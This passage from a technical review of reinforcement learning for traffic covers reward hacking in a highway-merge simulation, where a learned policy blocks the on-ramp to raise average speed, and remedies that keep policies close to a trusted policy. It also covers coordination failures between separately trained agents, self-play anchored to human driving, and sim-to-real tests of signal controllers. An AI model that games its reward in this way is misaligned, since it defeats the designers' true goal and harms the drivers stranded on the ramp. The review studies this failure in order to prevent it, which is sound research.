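They also tried to detect bad policies without using the intended reward, by measuring how differently each policy acted from a small trusted policy in the same situations. On the merge task with the average-speed reward, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. The detectors did better on some of the other flaws, but none was reliable on all of them.

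### Staying close to a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking by comparison with a trusted policy. In their traffic test, this policy imitates a standard model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

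This definition fits the merge well. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp permanently, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. That correlation may not hold in situations that ordinary drivers never create. Pan and colleagues probably found a negative correlation because they measured it on the learned policies' driving.

The remedy limits how far the new policy may depart from the trusted one. It compares the share of time that each policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments discounted. The measure of difference, the chi-squared divergence, is

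χ² = average of (new share/trusted share) − 1

where the average is over the new policy's driving. If r is the correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves on the trusted policy's by at least

(1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The proof requires that the new policy never enters a situation that the trusted one never enters.

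In a simplified example, a car is either standing on the ramp or moving. It stands 1 per cent of the time under the trusted policy and 50 per cent under the new one, so χ² is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (0.5/0.99) − 1, or about 24.3. With a correlation of 0.6, the subtracted term is 0.8 × √24.3, or about 3.9, so stopping would have to raise the proxy by 3.9 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement. If the car stood 2 per cent of the time under the new policy, the required increase would be only 0.08 standard deviations.

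The training program can't calculate these shares directly, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' driving apart and uses that network's output to estimate the ratio. It then subtracts a penalty for situations that are much more common under the new policy. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
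|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no limit | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, limit on the choice of action in each situation | −1.29 |
| Trained on average speed, limit on time spent in each situation and action | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a limit, the learned policy did about 25 times worse than the trusted one. With the best limit, it closed 84 per cent of the gap between the trusted policy and one trained on the true reward.

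The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At half the best strength, the median was still good (−1.35), but results varied very widely between runs. At a quarter, the median was −54. At five times the best strength, it was −1.85, which lost most of the improvement over the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by checking the true reward, but designers who need a proxy usually can't do that.

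*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that policies trained this way still entered situations the trusted policy never reached, where the proof doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues traced this to training the second network too little. Their method trains it for longer and prepares the policy for the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. The resulting policies did better on such worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true one. They chose the correlation setting by its worst-case result, which didn't require the true reward.

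### Correcting the reward itself

If designers know what the reward leaves out, they can add it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) adds a reward for completing the merge. *Z-Merge* (2025) instead penalises a car more heavily as it nears the end of the merging lane, so that it doesn't get stuck there, and also penalises actions that lengthen queues.

The form of the correction matters because the gain from blocking the ramp grows over time. In the example above, blocking earns 2 extra points for average speed every second, so after 50 seconds the gain exceeds a single bonus of 100 points for merging. A penalty for every second the car stands still grows along with the gain.

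Designers who don't know what is missing can ask people to compare results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) show a judge pairs of runs, one from the learned policy and one from a trusted policy, and learn a correction from the judge's preferences. The correction mainly lowers the reward for what the judge rejects. The method only matched the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, on the highway merge, but clearly beat them all in the other tasks. The judges were simulated and knew the true reward, and real people would be less consistent.

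### Describing what to avoid

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes how to build a reward function from a written description of the task, without any real or simulated driving. The description covers the goals, the outcomes to avoid and how to trade them off. For traffic, the outcomes to avoid include collisions, tailgating and jerky driving. Two copies of a language model, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, turn the task into a short list of measurable quantities. A program then generates pairs of imaginary results, such as fast traffic with small gaps and slower traffic with larger ones. The language model uses the description to pick the better result in each pair, and the program finds weights for the quantities that fit these choices.

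The test compared how the resulting reward and a target reward ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the target combined speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, the method scored −0.03, against 0.27 for asking the language model to write a reward directly. With a much more detailed description, drawn from the target's code, the method scored 0.20 and the direct request 0.17. When the target was average speed alone, both approaches scored at least 0.94.

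That high score is less reassuring than it looks, because a method that reproduces a target almost perfectly can have the same gap. The target here was average speed, the proxy that led to the blocked ramp. Its description also included a warning against cars getting stuck, but allowed for the possibility that one car might wait on the ramp to prevent a jam.

The exact formula for speed can narrow the gap. The first target squares each car's shortfall from a desired speed, so one stopped car counts heavily. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, the ten-car example scores 0.83 if everyone merges at 25 m/s and 0.68 if the ramp car stops. Blocking the ramp car scores higher only when there are more than 36 cars in all, instead of more than six.

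*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposes that designers document such choices in a report that they keep updating while the system is in use. The report would record what the system optimises, which alternatives the designers considered, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. Flow is one of the examples in the paper's appendix. For the merge, such a report could state that average speed stands in for commute time and that any ramp wait above two minutes counts as evidence against this assumption. Somebody would then have to measure ramp waits, which the reward doesn't require. The paper does not test whether these reports prevent failures.

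### What carries over to arriving unharmed

A reward for arriving unharmed closes the particular gap in the merge, because a car that never leaves the ramp never earns its +1. Whether the group still does better by leaving it there depends on the risk. Suppose the nine highway cars arrive in any case, and a failed merge makes two cars crash at a penalty of r each. Leaving the car on the ramp earns the team 9 points. If the merge fails with probability c, merging earns on average

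10 − c(2 + 2r)

Waiting is therefore better when c is above 1/(2 + 2r), which is 25 per cent when r is 1 and about one in 2,000 when r is 1,000. A group that can't yet merge with a risk below this threshold gets the best score by leaving the car stranded permanently, though people would want it to wait for a larger gap. The stranded car loses no more than its 1 point however long it waits, and human drivers stuck behind it affect the score only if the reward counts them.

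A reward can also give a crash the wrong value by accident. The target reward for speed, gaps and smoothness is 0 in any step with a collision, as its plain-language description specifies. But other steps can score below 0, so fairly gentle braking can score worse than a collision. For example, if the learned cars brake at 1 m/s² on average, the penalty is 0.9, and with a speed score of 0.8 the total is −0.1. The *Sim2Signal* score for traffic lights has a similar gap because it leaves out collisions.

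Penalizing a policy for straying far from what a trusted driver does could help with harms that nobody thought to list. Careful drivers seldom pass a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare, so the penalty would discourage such passes even if the reward has no term for cyclists. This approach is weaker for crashes, because a sample of trusted driving might contain none. A strong correlation between proxy and true reward in that sample would then be no evidence that the proxy scores crashes correctly.

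### Does sharing the reward make it worse?

In the merge, sharing the reward causes the fault. A ramp car rewarded only for its own speed earns 25 by merging and 0 by stopping, so it merges. A neighbourhood reward adds the speeds of the other nine cars, weighted by β, so merging earns 25 + 225β and stopping earns 270β. The car stops when β is above about 0.56. The selfish reward has a different gap, since it doesn't penalize the car for forcing others to brake.

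Other omissions affect more cars without making any one car's behavior worse. If the reward ignores how close a car passes to pedestrians, it gives the car no incentive to keep its distance, whether the car is scored alone or in a group. But if all the cars run the same network, they will all behave this way.

Sharing a reward within a fleet does nothing for people outside it, such as human drivers. Their trips became longer when self-driving cars chose routes selfishly in Ingolstadt, and Psarou and colleagues also found this in the French town of Provins.

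Large groups could also hide a fault in the reward for a while, because credit assignment gets harder for bad behaviour as well as good. If the ten cars are part of a network of 1,000, the stopped car raises the average speed by only 0.02 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that a more capable learner could still find the fault.

None of these studies trained separate cars with the same flawed reward, shared in one run and individual in another, which would be the most direct test of whether sharing the reward matters. In the Flow merge, one policy sets the acceleration of every learned car, so there is only one learner, and it is trained on a group score.

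## Tests with unfamiliar partners and human drivers

Cars trained by self-play practise with copies of themselves, but on a real road they would meet drivers who learned differently. The Tartu cars, for example, avoided each other at junctions but had not learned the priority rule that human drivers rely on.

### Why good partners fail with strangers

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, and each must swerve to its own left or right. They pass safely if both make the same choice. Self-play settles on one of the two, and the reward favours neither. If one company's cars learn to swerve left and another's learn to swerve right, cars from the same company always pass safely, but cars from different companies always collide. With ten equally good conventions instead of two, two separately trained fleets would match by chance only one time in ten.

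Researchers measure this by comparing a policy's self-play score, earned with copies of itself, with its cross-play score, earned with a policy from elsewhere. For two policies A and B, the cross-play score is

½ × [J(A in role 1, B in role 2) + J(B in role 1, A in role 2)]

where J is the expected return. The roles might be the car on the main road and the car on the side road. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with partners that an agent has never trained with, without talking or practising beforehand. Developers may agree on a general way of training, but not on a strategy for the particular task.

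Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game of pure conflict, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, but a convention for passing in a narrow street offers no such guarantee if the other driver follows a different one.

Scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, can depend heavily on the partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained with a standard self-play method scored 24.5 out of 25 with copies of themselves, 15.6 with policies from other runs of the same training program, and 4.0 with a bot that follows conventions human players use. Encouraging more random behaviour in training raised the score between separate runs to 24.4, but the score with the bot rose only to 4.4. High scores between training runs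 are therefore weak evidence that a policy will cooperate well with people.

### The emergency-vehicle experiment

Hammond and colleagues simulated a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on narrow sets of examples, teaching one the US rule of pulling over to the right and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images described each scene in words, and each tuned model used the description to pick an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run failed if the cars' moves blocked the emergency vehicle.

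The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 per cent), while a pair of untuned models failed in 2 of 40. With only 40 runs each, the exact rates are uncertain. The tuned pair's true rate is plausibly between 63 and 88 per cent, but the untuned pair's is unlikely to exceed 17 per cent, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The experiment's design limits the result more than the number of runs does. The researchers built in the disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how often separately developed cars would disagree. They also didn't test a pair tuned to the same country's rule, which would have shown whether fine-tuning alone caused some failures. The cars chose from a few actions described in text, without real sensors or continuous steering, and the models are now several generations old. A company would normally give its cars the rules of the country they drive in.

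Later tests of language models have given mixed results. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found high failure rates for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in seven of nine simple tasks. In one task, a player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is to a partner by switching on a light, but the two have not agreed what the light means. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, so signalling to a partner who guesses at random is worth 0 on average. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal, which secures a net gain of 5. Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took it to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each model's output described its own reading as natural or usual.

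Chirra and colleagues had much better results with newer models that could write, run and revise a program for two hours. In the simplest layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by plain self-play scored 172 when paired with copies of themselves and 36 when paired with agents from other training runs. The corresponding scores for programs written by GPT-6 Astra were 198 and 191. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

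Better reasoning may not be enough for two models to agree on which way to pull over. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or beat people at coordinating without communication, but consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on culture. Yielding rules also depend on culture, and two models that follow different rules need some clue about which one applies.

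### A Boston driver in Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested how policies that steer simulated cars handle clashing driving conventions. They trained one policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, who keep right, and another to imitate drivers in Singapore, who keep left. They then tested each policy in the other city. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their goal within a nine-second scene. On the mirrored map, traffic keeps to the side the policy learned.

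| Policy | Home city | Other city | Other city, mirrored map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 55.8 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Trained in Singapore | 55.5 | 36.7 | 38.2 |

In Singapore, 36.0 per cent of the Boston policy's trips ended with the car off the road, compared with 3.9 per cent that involved a collision. Some cars drifted onto the wrong side of the road and crashed head-on. But mirroring the map recovered less than 2 points of the loss, so driving on the other side of the road explains only a small part of it. Singapore's lanes are also often narrower, and its junctions are different.

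Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston policy further by self-play on a map of Singapore, penalising it for departing from its original driving. The share of cars that reached their goal rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, and the share of trips with a collision fell to 0.7 per cent. As in the TerraZero simulations, the cars' map data included the direction of traffic.

Five policies from separate training runs did as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues think this is because all five stayed close to the same human-like policy. All five reached their goals less often when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human driving, perhaps because they had learned to merge in ways that rely on the other driver's help.

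### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data self-play needs to train cars that fit in with human traffic. Each car gets +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Their method, "spiced" self-play, has two stages.

First, they train a network to copy human drivers from as little as 200 scenes of nine seconds, or 30 minutes in all. They use only the recording car's own path, driven by a person, because it is the cleanest data in each scene. They then freeze this network and train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, which is about 63 years of driving and takes 15 hours on one graphics processor. During this stage they add a penalty to the training loss:

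0.075 × Σ h(a) ln(h(a)/p(a))

Here h(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the human model and the new policy give to action a, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose the human model waits 80 per cent of the time in some situation and goes 20 per cent. If the policy does the same, the sum is 0. If it waits only 10 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.36. The policy can still depart from human habits where the reward makes that worthwhile.

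The table shows the results as percentages of 10,000 unseen scenes. In the last three columns, the policy drives one car and all other road users replay their recorded movements. The bottom row shows SMART, a larger model that learned by imitation from the whole Waymo dataset.

| Human driving data | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
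|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 52 days, imitation | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data brought little further improvement. But cars also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes that a car completed without any collision or leaving the road barely changed, from 96.7 per cent without human data to 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes. The human model may have caused the extra road departures, since it drives poorly itself. The human model trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37 per cent of scenes cleanly on its own.

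The remaining collisions were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measure severity by the change in the tested car's velocity on impact. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s, and the share of crashes above 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. These percentages don't match the reported crash counts, 213 and 62, so the calculation probably left some crashes out.

The measure also captures little of the harm to people outside the car. Under the paper's formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s changes velocity by only about 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 10 m/s.

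Human data also slowed the cars down, raising the average time to finish a scene from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Without it, the cars drove quickly through narrow gaps. Discounting future rewards encourages this because it favors finishing sooner.

The cars learned from 30 minutes of human driving, but the maps, starting positions and goals they practised with came from 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. With the same 30 minutes but only ten scenes to practise in, the at-fault collision rate was 14 per cent. Even the 0.7 per cent rate is high for real roads. If a car covers 100 metres per scene, it means one at-fault collision every 14 km.

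### What recorded traffic can test

The collision rate of cars trained without human data rose from 1.0 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves to 2.7 per cent in recorded traffic. One cause is that the recorded drivers followed conventions unfamiliar to the cars, and another is that recorded vehicles cannot react.

Suppose a car controlled by a learned policy pulls out at 10 m/s, 10 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s, and speeds up by 1 m/s every second. If the car behind slows by 1 m/s every second, the gap never falls below 3.75 metres. A copy of the policy might slow down like this, and so would many human drivers. But if the car behind is replayed from a recording in which it stays at 15 m/s, it hits the first car after 2.8 seconds.

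To allow for this, Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as at-fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the tested car was moving towards it. This correctly excludes collisions in which a recorded vehicle hits the tested car from behind, but it also excludes the collision in the example, where the tested car pulled out into a small gap. Collisions not counted as at-fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of human data, perhaps because the recorded vehicles could not brake for the slower cars.

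Recorded traffic can also make a policy look too good. If an oncoming driver braked to let the original car turn left, the recorded car brakes again no matter who is turning, so the tested car gets a gap that it didn't have to negotiate. Policies trained directly against recordings had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in recorded traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the car with simulated drivers who follow the middle of the lane and keep a safe gap to the car ahead. They ran this test and the one with recorded traffic on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed the most others. With recorded traffic, 30 minutes of human data lowered the at-fault rate from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent. With the simulated drivers, it fell only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. The benefit therefore looks smaller when the other cars can respond, although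 this test didn't include human drivers either.

### A larger model of human driving

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a reference model of human driving. The reference model learned from the Waymo dataset to choose each vehicle's next movement from a list of 200 short ones, much as a language model chooses the next word. Its input covers the whole scene, while each learned car's input covers only what is within 50 metres. After training, the cars drive without the reference model, using a network about one-fiftieth its size.

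SPACeR's main penalty compares the two sets of probabilities in the opposite direction:

Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/h(a))

The direction of the KL divergence affects which mistakes it penalises most. Suppose the policy gives a 10 per cent chance to something that people do 0.1 per cent of the time, such as cutting across a junction. The divergence is about 0.37 in SPACeR and 0.10 in spiced self-play. The two figures swap if people do something 10 per cent of the time and the policy gives it a 0.1 per cent chance. SPACeR's penalty is thus better suited to discouraging strange manoeuvres, and spiced self-play's to preserving common human ones.

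The table gives realism scores from a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. The second method is earlier and uses a small model of human driving. CAT-K is an improved version of SMART.

| Method | Realism |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.710 |
| Self-play with a small human model | 0.716 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| SMART, imitation | 0.720 |
| CAT-K, imitation | 0.766 |

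The small model helped little here, but Cornelisse and colleagues used one trained on 30 minutes of data to raise the same kind of score from 0.680 to 0.725. They ran 20 times as many steps, which may matter more than the size of the human model. SPACeR still reached 0.73 with a reference model one-tenth the usual size. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable because their test set-ups differ.

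The benchmark rewards a car for repeating what the recorded driver did, including recorded errors. In one scene, a car that drove straight on without touching the kerb lost points because the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

SPACeR's cars can also serve as traffic for testing other driving programs. Chang and colleagues tested 38 programs separately among recorded cars, CAT-K's cars and SPACeR's cars. The scores with SPACeR's cars matched the scores with recorded cars less closely than those with CAT-K's cars did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more. That is plausible, but only results from real roads could show which traffic gives the most accurate scores.

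### Choosing a remedy

Human data is the most direct way to teach unwritten habits, such as how large a gap to leave when merging, but it works only for the conditions it covers. Wang and colleagues note that a map doesn't capture a city's driving culture, so a policy anchored to Boston drivers may still drive like them in Singapore. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes training with a varied group of simulated partners, which could make a car less dependent on one driving style. Chirra and colleagues point out that this is resource-intensive, and that nobody knows how to build a group that covers everyone an agent will meet.

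Hand-written rules suit conventions that are already in the law, but turning them into rewards is difficult, as the gaps around Tartu's stop lines and yield lines showed. Gigaflow needed nine tuned reward terms. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues avoided that work by giving language models the human players' written conventions and asking for a program that follows them. They then trained a network by self-play with a penalty for departing from that program. The table shows scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and for the network trained with its program. The bot scores 21.1 when paired with itself.

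| Player | With copies | With the bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Program written without the conventions | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| Program written from the conventions | 21.8 | 20.3 |
| Self-play anchored to the second program | 24.3 | 21.7 |

The method in the last row resembles spiced self-play, but it uses a rulebook instead of recorded drivers. A highway code could serve as the rulebook for cars, but it is longer and vaguer than a guide to a card game, and real drivers don't always follow it. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

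Communication would settle many cases. Hammond and colleagues argue that if agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the others can fit in, since nobody gains by lying. This is a general argument, not a result from vehicles. In the emergency-vehicle experiment, a broadcast telling every car to move right would have been enough. Cars need a shared protocol so that a message means the same to all of them, and enough time to use it, since a car doing 14 m/s travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Cars with different owners might also exaggerate, for example by announcing that they can't stop. Pedestrians and drivers of older cars would not receive the messages, so communication can supplement safe driving among strangers but can't replace it.

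Vehicles that follow agreed conventions don't need to exchange messages to coordinate. Regulators or manufacturers could decide in advance who reverses in a narrow street, and human drivers could learn the rule as well. Hammond and colleagues say that such rules have to be easy to recognise and enforce. They also have to be local, because the US and Indian yielding rules each work well when all drivers follow the same one, but not when the two are mixed.

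No list of conventions covers every situation, so cars also need something safe to do when they are unsure. Hayler and colleagues gave their models a short set of shared principles for coordination, and in the game with the light the models then consistently chose the guaranteed 5 points. For a car, the equivalent is to slow down or stop. If every car does this, they can block the road, as in San Francisco, so they also need a way to decide which goes first. For example, each of two stopped cars could creep forward with a probability of one half every second, and stop again if the other is creeping too. Each second there would be a one-half chance that exactly one car moves, so the wait would average two seconds.

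## Transfer tests and field trials

A policy trained in a simulator has been exposed only to the traffic, detectors and signal hardware that the simulator models. The sim-to-real gap is the performance it loses under different conditions on the road. Most researchers estimate this gap by training in one simulated setting and testing in an altered one. Trials on real streets are much rarer, and few involve groups of learning agents.

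### One altered condition at a time

A team at Arizona State University trained the signal controllers in *Sim2Signal* (September 2026) in one simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, in place of real roads. The team first adjusted the simulators until a trained controller produced nearly the same average travel time in both, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then changed one condition at a time in SUMO, so that any large extra delay had to come from that change.

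| Gap | What differs from training | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy counts, dead lane detectors, detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres, or all three together | 16 |
| Action (delay) | A phase starts 20 to 60 seconds after the controller asks for it | 4 |
| Action (rules) | Signal rules forbid some phase changes and set minimum and maximum greens | 5 |
| Transition | Vehicles accelerate and brake differently, as in rain or snow | 4 |
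| Reward | The city's objective gives weight to things like emissions, conflicts or fairness | 4 |

The 33 settings cover ten road networks. Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou each have two, one with a single junction and one with 3 to 16. The team tested two learned controllers, deep Q-learning (DQN) and PressLight.

They also tested 18 methods for reducing the loss. The main types are:

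- **Domain randomisation** trains the policy under many random versions of the altered condition.
- **Stable representations** compress the detector readings into a summary that should change little when the detectors get worse.
- **Reconstruction** estimates the true readings from the faulty ones.
- **Prediction** estimates what the traffic will look like when a delayed phase finally starts.
- **Grounding** alters the policy's actions in the training simulator until the traffic there responds as it does in the target.
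- **Shielding** replaces a forbidden phase with the best allowed one.
- **Reward inference** estimates the weights in the city's objective from the overall scores of test policies.

Each method could use up to 300 one-hour runs, with at most 100 in the target simulator. On a real street, 100 runs would put live traffic under a controller still being adjusted for about four days.

### Why delayed signals do the most damage

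Delays in switching the lights caused larger losses than any other type of change. These delays occur at signals with countdown displays, because the lights can't switch until the countdown ends.

Suppose a controller decides every 10 seconds, each request takes effect 20 seconds later, and a queue needs 10 seconds of green to clear. The controller requests green at second 0, and again at seconds 10 and 20 because the queue is still there. The light turns green at second 20 and the queue clears by second 30, but the later requests keep the light green until second 50, so other drivers wait 20 seconds while an empty street has the green.

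The table shows average travel times in seconds for DQN with a 20-second delay. Delayed-Q uses a learned model to step through the pending requests and then chooses a phase for the traffic it expects. The fixed-time plan gives each phase 30 seconds and runs on its own clock, so the delay doesn't affect it.

| Network | DQN, no delay | DQN, delay | Delayed-Q, delay | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
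| Tempe, 1 junction | 151 | 516 | 167 | 198 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 82 | 554 | 96 | 133 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 71 | 346 | 85 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 83 | 498 | 136 | 107 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 1,070 | 622 | 559 |

When nothing corrected for the delay, DQN was slower than the fixed-time plan on all ten networks. Delayed-Q was faster than the plan on six, and PRLight, which predicts the traffic in one step instead of several, was faster on eight.

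Predicting queues helped more than training with the delay. A version of DQN that trained with the delay but acted on the current queues took 390 seconds on the larger Tempe network, compared with 96 for Delayed-Q. The prediction methods also helped when the real delay was longer than the 20 seconds they assumed. With a 60-second delay on the same network, Delayed-Q took 140 seconds and plain DQN took 526.

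These losses apply mainly to cities with countdown displays. An ordinary yellow and red clearance interval takes about five seconds, much less than the delays in the test. Rules that forbid certain phase changes were among the mildest problems, and shielding improved every method the team combined it with.

### When the remedies make things worse

Real detectors often fail. The team cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported nothing and the rest missed 29 per cent of their measurements on average, so almost half of all readings were missing.

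In the benchmark, a dead detector reports zero cars for the whole run. Of the detector problems, this caused the smallest typical loss and a shorter detection range caused the largest. The effect varied widely. For example, at one junction in Bullhead City, DQN's average travel time rose from 118 to 2,333 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 100 metres, while PressLight's was 131 seconds under the same conditions.

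On some networks, every remedy made results worse. At the single Ingolstadt junction, which had the lightest congestion, DQN with the noisiest detectors took 42 seconds without a remedy and between 50 and 123 seconds with one of the six remedies. On the larger Tempe network, when each detector had a one-in-five chance of being dead, PressLight took 106 seconds without a remedy and at least 142 with one. A controller that already performs well has little to gain from a remedy, and retraining it for harsher conditions can make it worse.

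The changes in driving behaviour had similarly uneven effects. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2.6, so they need 27 seconds instead of 5 to reach the top speed of 13.4 m/s, and far fewer get through each green. At the single Tempe junction, travel time under DQN reached 1,179 seconds in snow. The remedies cut it to between 214 and 247 seconds, compared with 221 under the fixed-time plan.

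For the reward gap, only reward inference improved on doing nothing, and the other two methods did worse. Reward inference could not do worse because it keeps the original policy as a candidate. The team also found a flaw in its fairness score, which at first compared how many cars each approach to the junction had sent through. In complete gridlock no approach sends any through, so a jammed junction scored as fairer than a working one. The team fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

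The size of a gap did not predict how much of it a remedy could close. Methods that estimated what had changed usually did better than methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to change.

The results probably overstate how well the remedies work, because the team reported the average of each method's five best evaluation runs for most gaps. They used one random seed, left out pedestrians and tested each kind of gap separately, although a real street would have late signals, broken detectors and unfamiliar drivers at the same time. Both controllers also learn separately at each junction, so the benchmark tests the weaknesses of groups of agents that share information only indirectly.

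### Training for demand that nobody expected

Traffic patterns change with school holidays, roadworks and football matches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a learned controller handles patterns it did not train on, using a SUMO simulation of one invented four-way junction. Unlike many earlier studies, it compares the controller with well-tuned actuated control, which many real signals use, and not just with a fixed plan.

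The controller follows the scheme that US signals use, in which two sequences of phases run side by side. At points called barriers, both sequences have to finish before either can go on, which keeps the main street and the cross street from getting green together. This scheme leaves eight possible pairs of phases. The program acts as a shield by removing any pair that the rules don't allow at that moment.

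The learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. A controller trained on one pattern of origins and destinations did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones. A controller trained on a varied set of patterns beat actuated control even on patterns unlike any it had seen. The junction has no right turns, and left turns never face oncoming traffic, so the test leaves out two conflicts that cause trouble on real streets.

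Pei and colleagues went further and trained a second program to make life difficult for their nine simulated Athens junctions. They started from a controller that had practised only with evenly spread traffic, 400 cars an hour from each of 12 entrances. Every 10 minutes, the second program chooses a blend of eight traffic patterns:

blended traffic = w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + … + w₈ × pattern 8

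The weights add up to 1. If one pattern sends 600 cars an hour from the north and another sends 200, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 480. The program earns a higher reward the longer the cars wait, so it learns to find the blends that the signals handle worst. Pei and colleagues then froze the program and retrained the signals on the traffic it produced.

Retraining shortened queues by up to 51 per cent and raised speeds by up to 38 per cent in the traffic patterns where the original controller had done worst. The retrained signals also did better on a different road network, based on Sioux Falls in the United States. Some of this gain may come simply from training on more than one pattern, since the original controller was trained on only one. A controller trained on an equal mixture of all eight patterns would be a fairer comparison.

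### Teams with missing detectors

*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied missing data in groups of junctions. Each simulated lane had a fixed probability of reporting zero for a whole hour. The controllers trained with the missing data, unlike those in *Sim2Signal*, so they had a chance to adapt. The method gives every junction its own network, a memory of earlier readings and short messages from its immediate neighbours. A central critic learns from the sum of all the junctions' rewards.

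The table shows average travel times in seconds for heavy traffic at 16 simulated junctions in Hangzhou.

| Controller | No lanes missing | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Deep Q-learning, one shared network | 304 | 360 | Did not converge |
| PressLight, one shared network | 306 | 363 | Did not converge |
| HAPPO, separate networks | 305 | 367 | 392 |
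| MAPPO, separate networks | 305 | 314 | 317 |
| HALight | 304 | 313 | 314 |

With complete data, all the learned controllers performed about equally well. With data missing from a fifth of the lanes, three of them were slower than the fixed-time plan, which needs no detectors. Separate networks helped MAPPO, but HAPPO, which updates its agents one after another, still performed poorly with them. Hu and colleagues suggest that errors caused by missing data may pass from one update to the next. Adding messages between neighbours made sequential training much more stable.

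HALight beat MAPPO by at most 3 seconds, less than the variation between test runs. On a second network of nine junctions, with heavy traffic and 40 per cent of lanes missing, HALight took 208 seconds and the fixed-time plan took 212, but HALight's result varied by 28 seconds between runs.

The simulated signals have no yellow, so switching costs them almost no time, which probably flatters controllers that can switch every 10 seconds.

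### False data and disrupted teams

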